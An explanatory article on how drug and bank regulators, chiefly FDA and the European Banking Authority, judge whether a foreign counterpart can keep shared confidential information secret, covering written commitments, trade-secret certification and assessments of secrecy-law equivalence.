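# How regulators check that a foreign counterpart can protect confidential information before sharing it

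## What a regulator risks when it shares confidential files abroad

Regulators in different countries often examine the same medicine, bank or reactor design, and each holds files that the others would find useful. Much of this material is confidential, and a regulator has little control over it after sending it abroad, so it first tries to judge whether the foreign authority can keep it secret. Drug, financial and nuclear regulators have each developed ways to judge this, and the same question now arises when governments want access to AI models.

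Suppose a company has told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exactly how it makes a medicine, and reviewers at Japan's drug agency, the PMDA, ask to see the description because they are considering the same medicine. FDA may now send it. FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment* to Japan, signed on 23 July 2026, records that the FDA Commissioner has certified the PMDA and a bureau of the Japanese health ministry as having the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. According to FDA's *International Arrangements*, a commitment of this kind must exist before FDA shares non-public information with a foreign authority, but it never obliges either side to share anything, and FDA still decides case by case.

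In this example, the FDA is the sender, the company owns the information, and the PMDA is the counterpart, a foreign authority that does a similar job to the FDA's.

The owner of the confidential information has the most to lose. A secret manufacturing process is valuable because competitors do not know it, and US courts include this in their definition of a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, for example, a trade secret must derive economic value from being secret. The owner cannot recover that value once a rival has learned the process.

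A regulator that shares confidential files abroad risks a lawsuit. In its staff guide *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), FDA warns that after an improper disclosure, the information's owner may seek damages from the agency and its employees, and that employees may face criminal penalties. The regulator also risks gradually losing information, since companies supply much of what regulators know. In *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995), a final rule on sharing, FDA argued that firms might stop submitting confidential data if every exchange between governments opened the data to the public.

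A counterpart that breaks a promise of confidentiality could lose its access to shared files. FDA has said since 1993 that it will end cooperative ventures with any government that does so. If FDA cut off Japan's PMDA, for example, PMDA would have to judge American medicines without FDA's files on them.

### The kinds of information at stake

Non-public information is anything a regulator holds that its own law protects from public disclosure. For a drug regulator, most of it belongs to companies, and US rules divide company information into trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012) defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or process goods and has a direct relationship to production.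 Confidential commercial information is a wider category that covers valuable business data of a type that firms customarily hold in strict confidence. FDA's January 1995 proposed rule, *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials*, gives sales statistics, customer and supplier lists, research data and operating costs as examples. The temperature at which a firm crystallises its active ingredient would normally be a trade secret, while the name of its solvent supplier would be confidential commercial information. FDA's rules are stricter about sharing trade secrets.

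Bank supervisory information is what examiners learn about a bank and what they think of it, such as its bad loans, private ratings and instructions to fix a weakness. A leak can expose the bank's customers as well as the bank, because the file may describe their affairs. A rumour that the supervisor doubts a bank can also lead depositors to withdraw their money.

Security-related nuclear information ranges from the guarding arrangements at a power station, which a government may restrict without classifying them, to classified material on enrichment or weapons. A competitor could profit from some of it, but the greater fear is that a saboteur or a state seeking nuclear weapons could use it, causing harm that an award of damages could not repair.

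How much checking makes sense depends heavily on who a leak would hurt and whether anyone could undo the harm. A regulator's own drafts are among the least risky files to share. FDA used to require a written promise of confidentiality before it would show a foreign agency a draft rule or guidance document. It dropped that requirement in 2000, reasoning in the Federal Register (2000) that an early leak would hurt only its own deliberations. The foreign agency must still have the legal authority to protect the draft, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015).

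### How protection fails

A counterpart can disclose confidential information without anyone breaking the law. A court may order it to produce a file, a parliamentary committee may demand one, or a journalist may request one under a public-records law. FDA promises to tell the Japanese authorities promptly about any judicial or legislative demand for their information and, if it has to comply, to take "all appropriate measures" to keep the material from the public.

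FDA's history shows how much depends on the details of a records law. Under its 1974 regulations, any record that the agency gave to one member of the public in an authorised manner became available to everyone, and FDA expressly declined to make an exception for foreign governments. It did not make one for confidential commercial information until 1993. Even in January 1995, FDA could not assure foreign agencies that it would keep their draft regulations from someone who filed a freedom-of-information request, and it acknowledged that this risk often made them hold back. A foreign regulator vetting FDA in those years would have found a well-run agency, and would have discovered the gap in its legal protection only by reading the law.

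A security breach is a different kind of failure, and good law does little to stop it. Hackers get into a server, or an official sends an attachment to the wrong address. In September 2026 Pharma Japan reported that the PMDA had suspended a review specialist for three days over a lost USB drive. Whatever was on the drive, a sender can anticipate this kind of loss only by looking at the recipient's practices, such as who may copy files, whether the copies are encrypted, and how quickly staff notice a missing device.

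A foreign regulator may also use a file for another purpose without making anything public. Four comments on FDA's 1995 proposal objected that foreign governments might use confidential data to benefit their own industries. A drug agency might also pass a file to its country's tax office, police or trade ministry. If the part of the government that receives the file has not given FDA a commitment, FDA classes the transfer as an unauthorised disclosure. A promise not to *publicly* disclose information would not cover this kind of misuse, which is presumably why the commitment to Japan has a separate clause restricting access to officials who need the material for authorised work. To check for this risk, a sender has to ask why the counterpart wants the file, who can give the counterpart orders, and what the counterpart's law allows it to do with the contents.

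### Four ways to check

The easiest method is to accept a signed statement from the counterpart that it has the legal power to protect the information and will not disclose it. Even asking for this statement can reveal a problem. According to the Federal Register, some foreign agencies hesitated to sign one for FDA because they were unsure which official had the authority, or because their own law might treat the statement as an international agreement that needed the legislature's consent.

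A signature does not prove that the statement is true or that the signatory will keep to it under pressure. If the signatory breaks the commitment, the sender may be unable to take it to court. FDA's commitment to Japan creates no rights or obligations under either country's law or international law. FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment* to Swissmedic, the Swiss drug regulator, dated June 2025, states that it "is not legally binding" and uses "should" for most of the duties that FDA "will" perform for Japan.

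Two of the comments in 1995 called the written statement "wholly inadequate" because foreign officials do not answer to FDA. FDA replied that it knew of no misuse or unauthorised disclosure since it had begun sharing under the 1993 rule, and that it would refuse to share with any government that could not assure it of protection. This record is limited evidence, because it covered only two years and in almost all cases the owner had known of the disclosure and agreed to it. It also does little to answer the worry about foreign industries, since a company may never find out that its process has helped a competitor overseas, and FDA would then receive no report. FDA conceded that it could not guarantee against leaks.

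Reading the counterpart's law takes more work, because someone has to find the statutes, translate them and work out how the exceptions operate. FDA helps its partners by listing the relevant American provisions in a footnote to each commitment, including the Trade Secrets Act and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. A reader may find that a records law has no exemption for foreign files, or that a secrecy duty covers staff but not contractors. Financial regulators have used such reviews to make formal findings that a foreign secrecy regime is equivalent to their own. However, a regulator can't tell from the text whether anybody obeys the law. The law may also change after the review, so FDA promises to tell Japan about any new law or policy that would affect its ability to keep its commitments.

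A regulator can check how a foreign counterpart handles confidential information by inspecting its security practices. It asks for policies and audit reports, questions the people who run the systems, and perhaps sends its own specialists. They may find shared passwords, missing access logs, or accounts that still work for former employees. An inspection can't reveal future court orders, and even a counterpart with excellent security may have to show a file to a minister who asks for it. The findings also describe the counterpart only as it was during the visit. Some authorities will be reluctant to host an inspection because it would show a foreign agency the weaknesses in their security.

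The most expensive method is assessment by a group of peers. Authorities that exchange the same kind of information agree on a standard, send assessors to each member in turn, and then rely on the results. Tax administrations do this before they exchange bank-account data automatically. The money goes on training assessors and repeating the visits; a single sender that uses a finished report pays very little. Assessors can compare law with practice, ask about past incidents and judge one country against another, which is more than most senders could do alone. But reports go out of date, and members who will soon be assessed themselves have a reason to be lenient. The group will also have set its standard for the information it usually exchanges, so a country's ability to protect tax records doesn't show that it can protect a reactor's security plan.

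FDA's test for sharing trade secrets, "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them, uses more than one of these methods. A lawyer can establish authority by reading the counterpart's laws, but demonstrated ability requires evidence of what the counterpart has done.

### What too much checking costs

Withholding information can also put people at risk, which is a reason not to make checks as thorough as possible. The strongest example among FDA's own cases comes from Haiti, where nearly 90 children died in an epidemic of kidney failure that investigators traced to contaminated liquid acetaminophen (paracetamol) made in the country. FDA examined the manufacturer, took samples, ran laboratory tests and wrote an inspection report. The Pan American Health Organization, which was helping Haiti's health ministry to investigate, asked for the report. FDA could not share it because it contained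 some confidential commercial information, and the rule then in force allowed disclosure to foreign governments but did not provide for disclosure to international organisations. FDA released the information only after learning that others had already made it public. According to the Federal Register, the number of dead or ill children was still rising at the time of the investigation, and officials did not know whether other products were contaminated.

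The delay in Haiti came from a gap in the rule, not from the organisation failing a vetting, and FDA's account does not establish that it caused any deaths. Slow vetting would have the same effect on an investigator waiting for a file. FDA had faced a similar problem within the United States. Before it could show confidential company data to a state official, it had to either commission that person, which meant reviewing qualifications and issuing credentials, or put the state under contract. FDA called commissioning "too rigorous, costly, and time-consuming" for emergencies. In one case, a state wanted to revoke the licence of a doctor who was illegally importing unapproved drugs, and FDA had to remove information vital to the case from its records before sending them.

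More often, the loss is a missed chance to work together. Foreign agencies that could not sign the promise FDA once required for draft documents never saw the drafts, so they could not work on them with FDA. A pharmaceutical trade association thought the requirement was no great burden, though it did not have to sign the promise itself. PharmTech reported that confidentiality arrangements between the United States and the European Union, dating from 2003, did not allow a complete exchange. Regulators on the two sides could share full inspection reports, and so concentrate their inspectors on the riskier factories, only after FDA formally recognised that its European counterparts could protect the contents.

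A regulator can avoid having to vet a foreign counterpart by letting the company that owns the information share it. In November 2026, FDA announced a programme that gives a company a minimally redacted copy of the agency's assessment of its drug, which the company can pass to regulators abroad that it trusts (FDA, 2026). The first drug included was lenacapavir, which prevents and treats HIV, and FDA intends to extend the programme to all novel drugs and biologics in January 2027. But this works only if the company wants the foreign regulator to have the file. FDA has kept the power to share confidential commercial information without consent where, for instance, it suspects the company of fraud, or where asking would alert a manufacturer to an enforcement action. The company then does not know that its information has gone abroad, and depends entirely on FDA's judgement of the counterpart.

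## How drug regulators choose between a written promise and a formal certification

When FDA shares a company's information abroad without asking the company, the company's main protection is FDA's check on the foreign authority. FDA accepts a written promise from that authority for confidential commercial information. It shares trade secrets about how a product is made only if the company gives written permission, a foreign scientist reads the files inside FDA, or there is a formal certification that the foreign authority can keep such secrets.

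### The written promise

In 1974, FDA refused to treat foreign governments differently from the public. It recalled in 1995 that it had done so because it expected to publish summaries of safety and effectiveness data, which it thought would meet foreign regulators' needs. By 1992, FDA had changed its mind. Pink Sheet's *FDA Could Share "Confidential" Information With Foreign Governments* reported a proposal to establish that foreign officials "are not members of the public", so that FDA could give them a document without having to release it to everyone. FDA made this a final rule in November 1993.

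Under 21 CFR 20.89 (FindLaw's copy, as of January 2025), the foreign agency must give FDA a written statement establishing its authority to protect confidential commercial information from public disclosure. It must also commit in writing not to disclose what it receives unless the company gives written permission or FDA confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential. FDA needs both because an agency might have the legal power to keep a file secret and still choose to publish it, or might promise secrecy without having that power.

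An FDA official must then determine that at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The company has authorised the disclosure in writing.
- Disclosure would serve public health, because it would give the foreign government information about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation.
- The recipient is a foreign scientist who is visiting FDA for a joint review or long-term training and who reads the information there.

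The company's consent and the benefit to public health are reasons to share, but neither shows that the counterpart can keep the information confidential. When FDA shares for either reason, it relies on the two written assurances and any other checks it chooses to make. FDA said in the Federal Register in 2000 that it examines why the foreign body needs the information, which statutes and regulations would protect it, and who will receive it. These checks are mostly legal, and FDA did not mention computer security or past leaks.

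FDA excludes some recipients because of their legal form. When it extended the rule to international organisations in 2000, it left out private and non-governmental ones. A commenter had warned that their employees might not be legally bound to secrecy, and FDA reasoned that organisations set up by governments generally have such obligations. An international organisation must also give assurances for both itself and the individual who will receive the information. Another commenter wanted each organisation to submit its charter, membership and internal confidentiality rules. FDA declined to create a formal application because the United States already belonged to the organisations most likely to ask, but it said it would seek whatever documents it needed from any others.

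Many FDA officials can approve this kind of sharing. FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) lists the authorised officials in 96 entries, many of which cover several people, and each official may approve a series of disclosures at once. In 2000 a commenter asked FDA to let only the Commissioner release confidential commercial information to international organisations. FDA refused because delegation had made its exchanges more efficient.

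### Reading the files at FDA

The rule on visiting scientists differs because FDA keeps physical control of the information. The joint review must be in the interest of public health, and the scientist must sign a personal commitment to protect confidentiality. The scientist must also give written assurance that they have no financial interest in the industry that would disqualify an FDA advisory committee member from the same matter.

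Suppose the scientist's home agency has poor computer security. If FDA emailed the file there, its safety would depend on the agency's servers and staff and on the country's records law. If the scientist reads the file at FDA instead, the home agency never holds a copy that hackers could steal from its servers or a journalist could obtain through a public-records request. FDA can then rely more on its own supervision of the scientist and less on the home agency's safeguards.

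This only partly replaces trust in the home agency, because the scientist will remember some of what they read, such as a crystallisation temperature or the name of a solvent. FDA can't supervise what the scientist tells a superior months later. The home agency must therefore still provide its statement of authority and its commitment, as it would if FDA were sending the file.

FDA may show a visiting foreign scientist trade secrets when the joint review or training requires it. Under the 1993 rule, this was the only way a foreign official could see a manufacturing trade secret without written permission from the company that submitted it. For these disclosures, the rule relies on section 708 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the U.S. Code, that section contained only a provision on contractors until 2012, which let FDA give confidential information to outsiders who needed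 it for contract work and took the security precautions FDA prescribed. Legally, the visiting scientist was therefore closer to a contractor than to a foreign government.

*Prioritization of Requests for Training and Visits by Foreign Regulatory Agencies* (2000, revised 2022) sets out the precautions that FDA's drug centre takes with ordinary foreign visitors. The security office runs a background check on each visitor before the visit. Staff must keep visitors away from FDA's computers, telephones, external drives and private offices, and from all confidential documents. The policy covers short visits and training, not joint reviews, but it shows the kinds of physical control that FDA can apply.

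Supervised reading takes a lot of staff time. The drug centre keeps foreign visits to a minimum because they disrupt its reviews, and it encourages staff to consider a virtual meeting first. A joint review of one drug may justify the time and disruption, but a foreign regulator that wants FDA's inspection reports on hundreds of factories would need copies.

### Certification for trade secrets

In July 2012, Congress made it possible to send such copies by adding section 708(c) to the Act. Under that section, the US health secretary must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secret information from disclosure". The secretary may delegate this decision only to the Commissioner of FDA, who makes it in practice.

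The foreign government must also sign a written agreement to protect the information until the company gives written permission to disclose it or the secretary declares a public health emergency relevant to the information.

Even then, FDA may send manufacturing trade secrets in only two situations. In the first, the information concerns a factory inspection. The foreign government must have the authority to obtain such information by other means and must agree to use it only for civil regulatory purposes. The authority requirement limits what the company stands to lose, because the foreign regulator could have obtained the information without FDA.

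The second situation covers other trade secrets and has a stricter test. FDA must have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to people or animals. FDA may then send the information as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that it may need to start one.

Even with Japan's 2026 certification, section 708(c) does not let FDA share a manufacturing process with the PMDA just because the PMDA is reviewing the same medicine. FDA could share the process if it were part of the information about a factory inspection, or if FDA suspected that the drug causes serious harm. Otherwise, FDA would need the company's written permission.

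Once the Commissioner has certified a counterpart, less senior officials decide what to send. FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) lists 20 groups of officials who may release trade secrets in the permitted situations. The Commissioner therefore decides the question that FDA has to answer least often, which is whether the counterpart can keep a secret. The officials who handle individual requests can then work quickly, but any mistake in the certification carries over into their decisions.

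### What a British agency promised in 2017

The Veterinary Medicines Directorate (VMD) regulates animal medicines in the United Kingdom. In October 2017 it signed a commitment, which FDA has published, recording that the Commissioner had certified it. The VMD made six promises in return:

1. It has the authority to protect non-public information that FDA provides in confidence. This is the statement that 21 CFR 20.89 requires. The VMD cites no British statute in support, so a reader who wants to check the claim has to find the law.
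2. It will not publicly disclose the information without written authorisation from the owner, or from the individual concerned if the information is personal. It may also disclose the information if FDA confirms in writing that it is no longer non-public.
3. It will protect trade secrets from disclosure until it has the company's written permission or a declaration of a relevant public health emergency. The word "publicly" does not appear here, so the promise seems to cover disclosure to other parts of the British government as well.
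4. It has the authority to obtain trade secrets about drug-factory inspections by other means, and it will use those from FDA only for "civil, administrative regulatory purposes". On a plain reading, it could not use them to prosecute a company for a crime.
5. It will tell FDA promptly if a court or legislature demands the information, and will try to keep the material from the public, as FDA later promised Japan.
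6. It will tell FDA promptly about any change to British law, or to relevant policies or procedures, that would affect its ability to keep these promises.

The VMD had already signed a commitment in August 2011, under 21 CFR 20.89 alone. Certification added the third and fourth promises in 2017, and both closely follow the wording of section 708(c). FDA's *VDM UK* records that in 2011 the VMD had also agreed to restrict FDA's information to staff and agents who needed it for their work and had a legally enforceable duty to protect it. The 2017 commitment omits this promise, although it covers more sensitive material. FDA may have considered the certification sufficient assurance on this point, but the document gives no reason for the change.

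The promise to report changes in law matters because neither section 708(c) nor the VMD's commitment sets a date for renewing the certification. The Commissioner's judgement stands until the VMD reports a change or FDA decides to review it. In 2017 the United Kingdom was preparing to leave the European Union, so FDA had good reason to expect legal changes. The VMD would find it hard to overlook a new statute, but it might miss a court ruling that narrows an exemption in a records law, or fail to see that the ruling affects FDA's files.

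None of the six promises concerns encryption, staff screening or audits. The VMD also did not expressly promise to report a leak, although FDA wrote in its 2023 staff guide that counterparts have committed to report breaches within a day of discovering them.

### The European Union's more qualified promise

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the whole EU, and the European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, signed a similar commitment in 2017. FDA needed a new arrangement because it and the EU had agreed that March to rely on each other's factory inspections. According to *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017), European regulators had sent FDA unredacted inspection reports for years and received redacted ones in return. The redacted reports were of limited use in deciding whether to act against an American factory.

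The Commissioner certified both bodies, yet they promised less than the VMD did. In the text FDA published, they claim authority to protect information only "if and insofar as" it falls within the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents, as the EU's Court of Justice interprets them. These exceptions include protections for commercial interests and the purpose of inspections. If someone requests an FDA file, the two bodies will "in good faith rely on any appropriate exceptions" to refuse. They do not promise that the refusal will succeed, and the requester can challenge it in court.

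FDA might also learn of an official demand later than it would like. The EU bodies will tell FDA about a court order or parliamentary inquiry only to the extent that this does not harm the proceedings, and they will first ask the court or parliament for permission to do so.

The EU bodies may be as safe as the VMD as recipients, despite these qualifications. British law also gives people a right to request official documents, and British courts can order an agency to produce them. The EU bodies spelled out the limits of their authority to protect FDA's information, while the VMD said only that it had that authority. The EU text shows that a counterpart can pass FDA's test without an absolute power to refuse disclosure.

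The EU's structure created a further problem because the EMA works closely with the national medicines regulators of the member states. Certifying the EMA would achieve little if it could pass trade secrets to regulators that FDA had not checked. The two EU bodies may share FDA's trade secrets only with national regulators that have their own arrangement with FDA covering the same information. They must also tell FDA promptly when they do so and warn the recipient that the material is a trade secret. FDA confirmed that it would have to sign an agreement with each EU country before sharing unredacted inspection reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*).

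This process was slow. FDA signed its commitment to Portugal's food and veterinary authority in March 2023, more than five years after the agreement with the EMA. FDA has also adjusted its terms to how a country is governed. If Spain's medicines agency needs to tell regional authorities about a matter that involves FDA's information, FDA requires it to describe the matter in general terms, redact anything non-public, and get FDA's agreement to the text first.

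### How the EU bodies checked FDA

The two EU bodies appear to have asked for less when they were sending information to FDA. FDA's commitment to them contained only four promises, on its legal authority, public disclosure, official demands for the files and changes in American law. The document records the FDA Commissioner's certification of the EU bodies, but no European certification of FDA.

FDA supported its claim of authority with the footnote listing American laws that it gives its partners. FDA's *EMA Europe* similarly states that, for an earlier arrangement with the EMA, FDA "has affirmed" that it had authority under named American statutes to protect what the EMA sent. The published European test therefore consists of a promise and a legal basis that the reader can look up. EMA officials may have examined more in private.

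European regulators were willing to send full inspection reports on the kind of assurance that FDA accepts only for less sensitive information, which let them start sharing years earlier. However, nothing they published required FDA to show a "demonstrated ability" to protect secrets, as American law requires of European regulators.

### What counts as demonstrated ability

FDA does not appear to have published what evidence it uses. Section 708(c) does not define "demonstrated ability". The commitments with the British, EU and Portuguese authorities repeat the phrase without saying how the counterpart met the test, and FDA's 2023 staff guide on leaks contains no criteria for it. Another FDA staff guide, on sharing non-public information with foreign officials, might contain criteria. It is listed in FDA's *General Administration, Volume III*.

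A counterpart's record under earlier arrangements is one plausible form of evidence. The VMD's first commitment had been in place for six years when the Commissioner certified the agency. The Commission's health department had exchanged confidential information with FDA under a 2005 arrangement, and the EMA had done so under a 2010 arrangement. But leaks can go unnoticed, and a clean record is weak evidence that a counterpart can protect trade secrets if FDA had removed them before sending the files.

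A better test might be how the counterpart handles its own applicants' confidential information. A medicines regulator has to examine how companies make their products, so it will usually have years of experience with the kind of information FDA wants to protect. FDA could ask how often that information has leaked and what the regulator did about it, and could also inspect the regulator's systems. The commitments don't show whether FDA did either.

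The timing of the EU certification can be explained in two ways. FDA had the legal power to certify from 2012, but Schwartz wrote that until 2017 it had "presumably been unwilling or unable" to do so for the European authorities. The delay could mean that FDA examined them thoroughly before it was satisfied. Or FDA may have had little reason to complete the certification until the inspection agreement of March 2017 made full reports necessary, since it certified them within five months of that agreement.

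A regulator's wish to cooperate could influence its decision about a counterpart. *Introduction to FDA's Office of Trade and Global Partnerships* (Rieras and Noriega, 2024) describes an office that negotiates agreements to recognise other countries' inspections and also oversees the drafting and clearance of confidentiality commitments. Its staff have to make sure that arrangements for exchanging information are in place before an inspection agreement can work well, so they have a reason to hope that the counterpart passes. Reserving the certification for the Commissioner provides a check, although the Commissioner may want the agreement too.

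If FDA has sent details of a company's process abroad, the company can verify that the Commissioner certified the recipient and that the recipient signed a commitment, but not whether the certification rested on a close inspection, a legal memo or a good working relationship. Other regulators can't tell either. If Health Canada were considering sending a file to Portugal's veterinary authority, it could infer from FDA's certification only that FDA was willing to take the risk. Health Canada would still need to make its own enquiries, because FDA may have certified the authority without anyone examining its servers. The commitments also don't show whether FDA has turned any authority down, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test is.

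FDA has a good reason to keep its detailed findings private, since a published list of a counterpart's security weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal the files. But it could publish the questions it asks, the kinds of evidence it accepts and the date of its last review without exposing anyone's systems. For now, outsiders can examine only the legal half of the test.

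## How to read another country's secrecy law

European bank supervisors publish more of their legal checks than the FDA does. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for national supervisors, keeps a public list of foreign authorities whose secrecy rules it considers equivalent to the EU's. Equivalent rules protect information as well as the EU's own, though not necessarily in the same way. For every authority on the list, the EBA names the articles of law it relied on, so a drug or nuclear regulator could copy the method for its own counterparts.

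### Why bank supervisors need a finding of equivalence

An international bank has a supervisor in each country where it operates. In the EU, these supervisors meet as a "supervisory college" to compare what they know about the bank. If an Italian bank owns a bank in Brazil, the college and the Brazilian central bank will each want information from the other. The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) quotes the EU rule that a foreign supervisor may take part "where appropriate", and only if its confidentiality requirements are equivalent "in the opinion of all competent authorities". A single member that disagrees could therefore prevent the Brazilian central bank from taking part.

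The EBA assesses Brazilian law on behalf of all members, so they do not each have to do it themselves. It published its first findings in 2015, and in 2022 it extended them to cooperation agreements outside the colleges, on matters such as payment services, money laundering and failing banks.

National authorities must tell the EBA whether they follow the list, and the EBA treats silence as non-compliance. In the EBA's *Recommendations compliance table* (2015), 29 authorities reported that they complied with the first list, three said they intended to, none refused, and Lithuania's did not answer in time. Sharing one list saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in reading one country's law would affect every authority that follows the list.

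Even when a foreign supervisor is on the list, the members of a college must still decide whether its participation is appropriate before it can join. The EBA's guidelines contain no advice on that decision.

### What an assessor looks for

The EBA's *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022) sets out four principles. The foreign law must have a concept of confidential information, impose a duty of professional secrecy, limit how the authority may use the information, and limit who else may receive it.

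To meet the principle on confidential information, the law must make clear what it protects. The EBA has in mind non-public information that someone received while working for the authority, excluding summaries too general to identify any bank. A law that protected only trade secrets might cover a bank's pricing model but not an examiner's opinion that the bank's managers are incompetent. The assessor also asks when information stops being confidential, since a file might lose its protection after some years.

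The definition may not be in a statute. For both Japanese authorities on the list, the EBA cites a May 1978 Supreme Court judgment that it notes is available only in Japanese, so an assessor who read only translated statutes would miss it.

The duty of professional secrecy must cover everyone who works for the authority, as well as outside auditors and experts, and it must continue after they leave. A typical gap would be a law that bars only "officials" from disclosing information, because a software consultant or an examiner who retired last week might not count as an official. The EBA cites the Hong Kong banking supervisor's policy on what staff may do after their employment ends.

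The law must also limit how the authority itself uses the information. A foreign law that forbade only disclosure would leave officials free to use the information to help a state-owned competitor. EU law lets bank supervisors use confidential information for purposes such as checking that a bank meets its legal conditions, imposing penalties and defending their decisions in court. The EBA's standard is fairly generous, because the foreign law may define the permitted purposes "explicitly or implicitly". An assessor can therefore infer a limit from a general description of the authority's tasks.

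Under the principle on onward disclosure, the law should allow the authority to pass information only to particular recipients, in clearly defined circumstances. EU law lists recipients such as other financial supervisors, central banks and the bodies that wind up failed banks. A parliamentary inquiry may receive information only if it has a precise mandate to investigate the supervisor, strictly needs the information and has its own duty of secrecy. If the information came from another EU country, the authority that supplied it must also expressly agree. The International Monetary Fund may take away only aggregate or anonymised data and must read anything more detailed on the supervisor's premises. A foreign law that allowed disclosure "to any public body in the public interest" would fail this test because it would neither limit disclosure to particular recipients nor require them to keep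 the information secret.

The EBA has four principles and records sanctions for breaches separately, as additional information. This may be because the EU's main banking directive does not describe the consequences of a breach. An assessor looks for offences, penalties and a procedure for enforcing them, and also for "evidence of previous relevant and successful enforcement action". This is the only evidence of actual practice that the EBA's principles call for. The published entries cite only the rules and contain no such evidence.

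### A worked entry: Abu Dhabi Global Market

Abu Dhabi Global Market is a financial free zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with its own commercial law. Its regulator, the Financial Services Regulatory Authority, has the first entry in the EBA's 2022 list. The EBA matched these provisions to its principles:

| What the EBA looked for | Provisions it cited |
|---|---|
| Notion of confidential information | Sections 198, 203, 204 and 258 of the Financial Services and Markets Regulations |
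| Duty of professional secrecy | Sections 198 and 204 of the Regulations; Article 12(16) of Law No. 4 of 2013; the regulator's code of conduct, confidentiality policy and employment contracts; Article 379 of the UAE Penal Code |
| Limits on use | Sections 199, 215 and 216 of the Regulations |
| Limits on onward disclosure | Sections 198 and 199 of the Regulations |
| Sanctions (additional information) | The code of conduct; Article 379 of the UAE Penal Code |

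Section 198 appears under three of the four principles. One section can meet all three if it forbids certain people to disclose a defined kind of information. Section 199 appears under both use and onward disclosure, so it presumably contains the exceptions. A sender should read section 199 especially carefully, because a broad exception there could undo the protection in section 198.

The texts that impose the secrecy duty differ in strength. The regulator can change its own confidentiality policy but not the Penal Code. An employment contract binds only the people who sign it, so if the Regulations did not cover consultants, the staff contracts would not bind them either.

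The EBA also cites the Application of English Law Regulation 2015. Its title suggests that the duty may rest partly on English law, so an assessor might have to read English court decisions to understand it.

The EBA gives only its overall finding, "Equivalent", without reasons. The entry shows that the EBA tested the regulator only against the EU's banking directive, so a supervisor that wanted to send the regulator files on money laundering would need to check the EU's separate secrecy rules on that subject.

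### The December 2025 update

In December 2025 the EBA amended the list. The new guidelines from the EBA (2025) cover seven authorities in six countries:

| Authority | EU rules the EBA tested it against | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) | Money laundering | New; two other Australian authorities were already listed |
| National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), China | Banking, failing banks | Replaces its predecessor's entry |
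| Central Bank of Montenegro | Banking, money laundering | Adds money laundering |
| Superintendency of Bank, Insurance and Pension Fund Administrators (SBS), Peru | Banking, payments, money laundering, failing banks | New |
| National Bank of Serbia | Banking, money laundering | Adds money laundering and updates the law |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), UK | Banking, payments, money laundering, failing banks | New |
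| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), UK | Banking, payments, money laundering, failing banks | New |

In 2015, when they were still EU supervisors, the two British authorities told the EBA that they would follow its first list. Once the UK left the EU, they became foreign authorities, and the EBA had to assess them like any others.

In January 2026 the EBA and its two sister agencies for insurance and securities markets signed an agreement with British regulators to share information about technology companies that banks depend on. A different EU law governs that work, so the agencies first assessed British secrecy rules again, this time against that law, according to the EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs targeted equivalence assessment of DORA confidentiality and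 professional secrecy regimes* (2026) used the same four principles as the earlier assessment. A counterpart that passes for one kind of information may therefore need a new check for another, although the second check should be quick if the same statutes apply.

The EBA also extended its guidelines to the EU's new rules on crypto-assets, but it had not yet assessed any foreign authority against them.

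### What the Chinese entry establishes

China's entry is a useful test of the method because many readers will doubt that a statute shows much about how the Chinese state treats a foreign bank's confidential information.

The finding predates the 2025 announcement, since China was already on the 2015 list, according to Mondaq's *European Banking Authority makes recommendations on equivalence of confidentiality regimes*. In May 2023 the NFRA replaced the regulator that the EBA had assessed. The EBA (2024) kept the positive finding after the NFRA confirmed that its predecessor's secrecy regime was still in place. In the 2025 entry, the EBA cites the same provisions as in 2022, with the regulator's name updated.

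For the duty of secrecy, the EBA cites China's banking supervision law, its Civil Servant Law, and separate rules for seconded and contract staff, whom a weaker regime might not cover. For sanctions, it cites a regulation on punishing civil servants. For onward disclosure, it cites laws on civil procedure, criminal procedure and tax collection, so the assessors seem to have considered how courts, investigators and tax officials might obtain a file.

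The entry does not show whether China has ever punished anyone for leaking supervisory information, how often its courts have demanded a file, or what would happen to an NFRA official who refused an improper request from a superior. The EBA cites a decree on the national intelligence system in Peru's entry but no intelligence law in China's, and a reader can't tell whether the assessors found none relevant or did not look.

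Even some of the legal details need checking. The EBA cites the Civil Servant Law with two different dates, 2003 and 2018. It also describes the NFRA as equivalent under four EU laws in the introduction to the guidelines, but marks only two in the NFRA's entry, those on banking and failing banks. A supervisor that wanted to send the NFRA a file on money laundering should ask the EBA whether two or four is correct.

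The entry for the US Federal Reserve, like China's, consists of citations and gives no evidence about practice. Someone who trusts the American entry more is relying on what they know about American courts and newspapers, which the EBA's method does not measure.

### How public-records laws cut into secrecy

A country can impose a strict duty of secrecy on its officials and also give the public a right to see their documents. Under a public-records law, a regulator can refuse a request only if an exemption applies. The EBA cites such laws in its entries for Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Peru and the United States, among others. For Mexico, it relies partly on the transparency law to establish what counts as confidential.

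An assessor has to read the secrecy law and the records law together. Some exemptions in the records law cover companies' information but not a foreign regulator's letters. Others require the regulator to weigh secrecy against the public interest, which makes the result harder to predict. The assessor also has to check whether the regulator or a court makes the final decision on disclosure.

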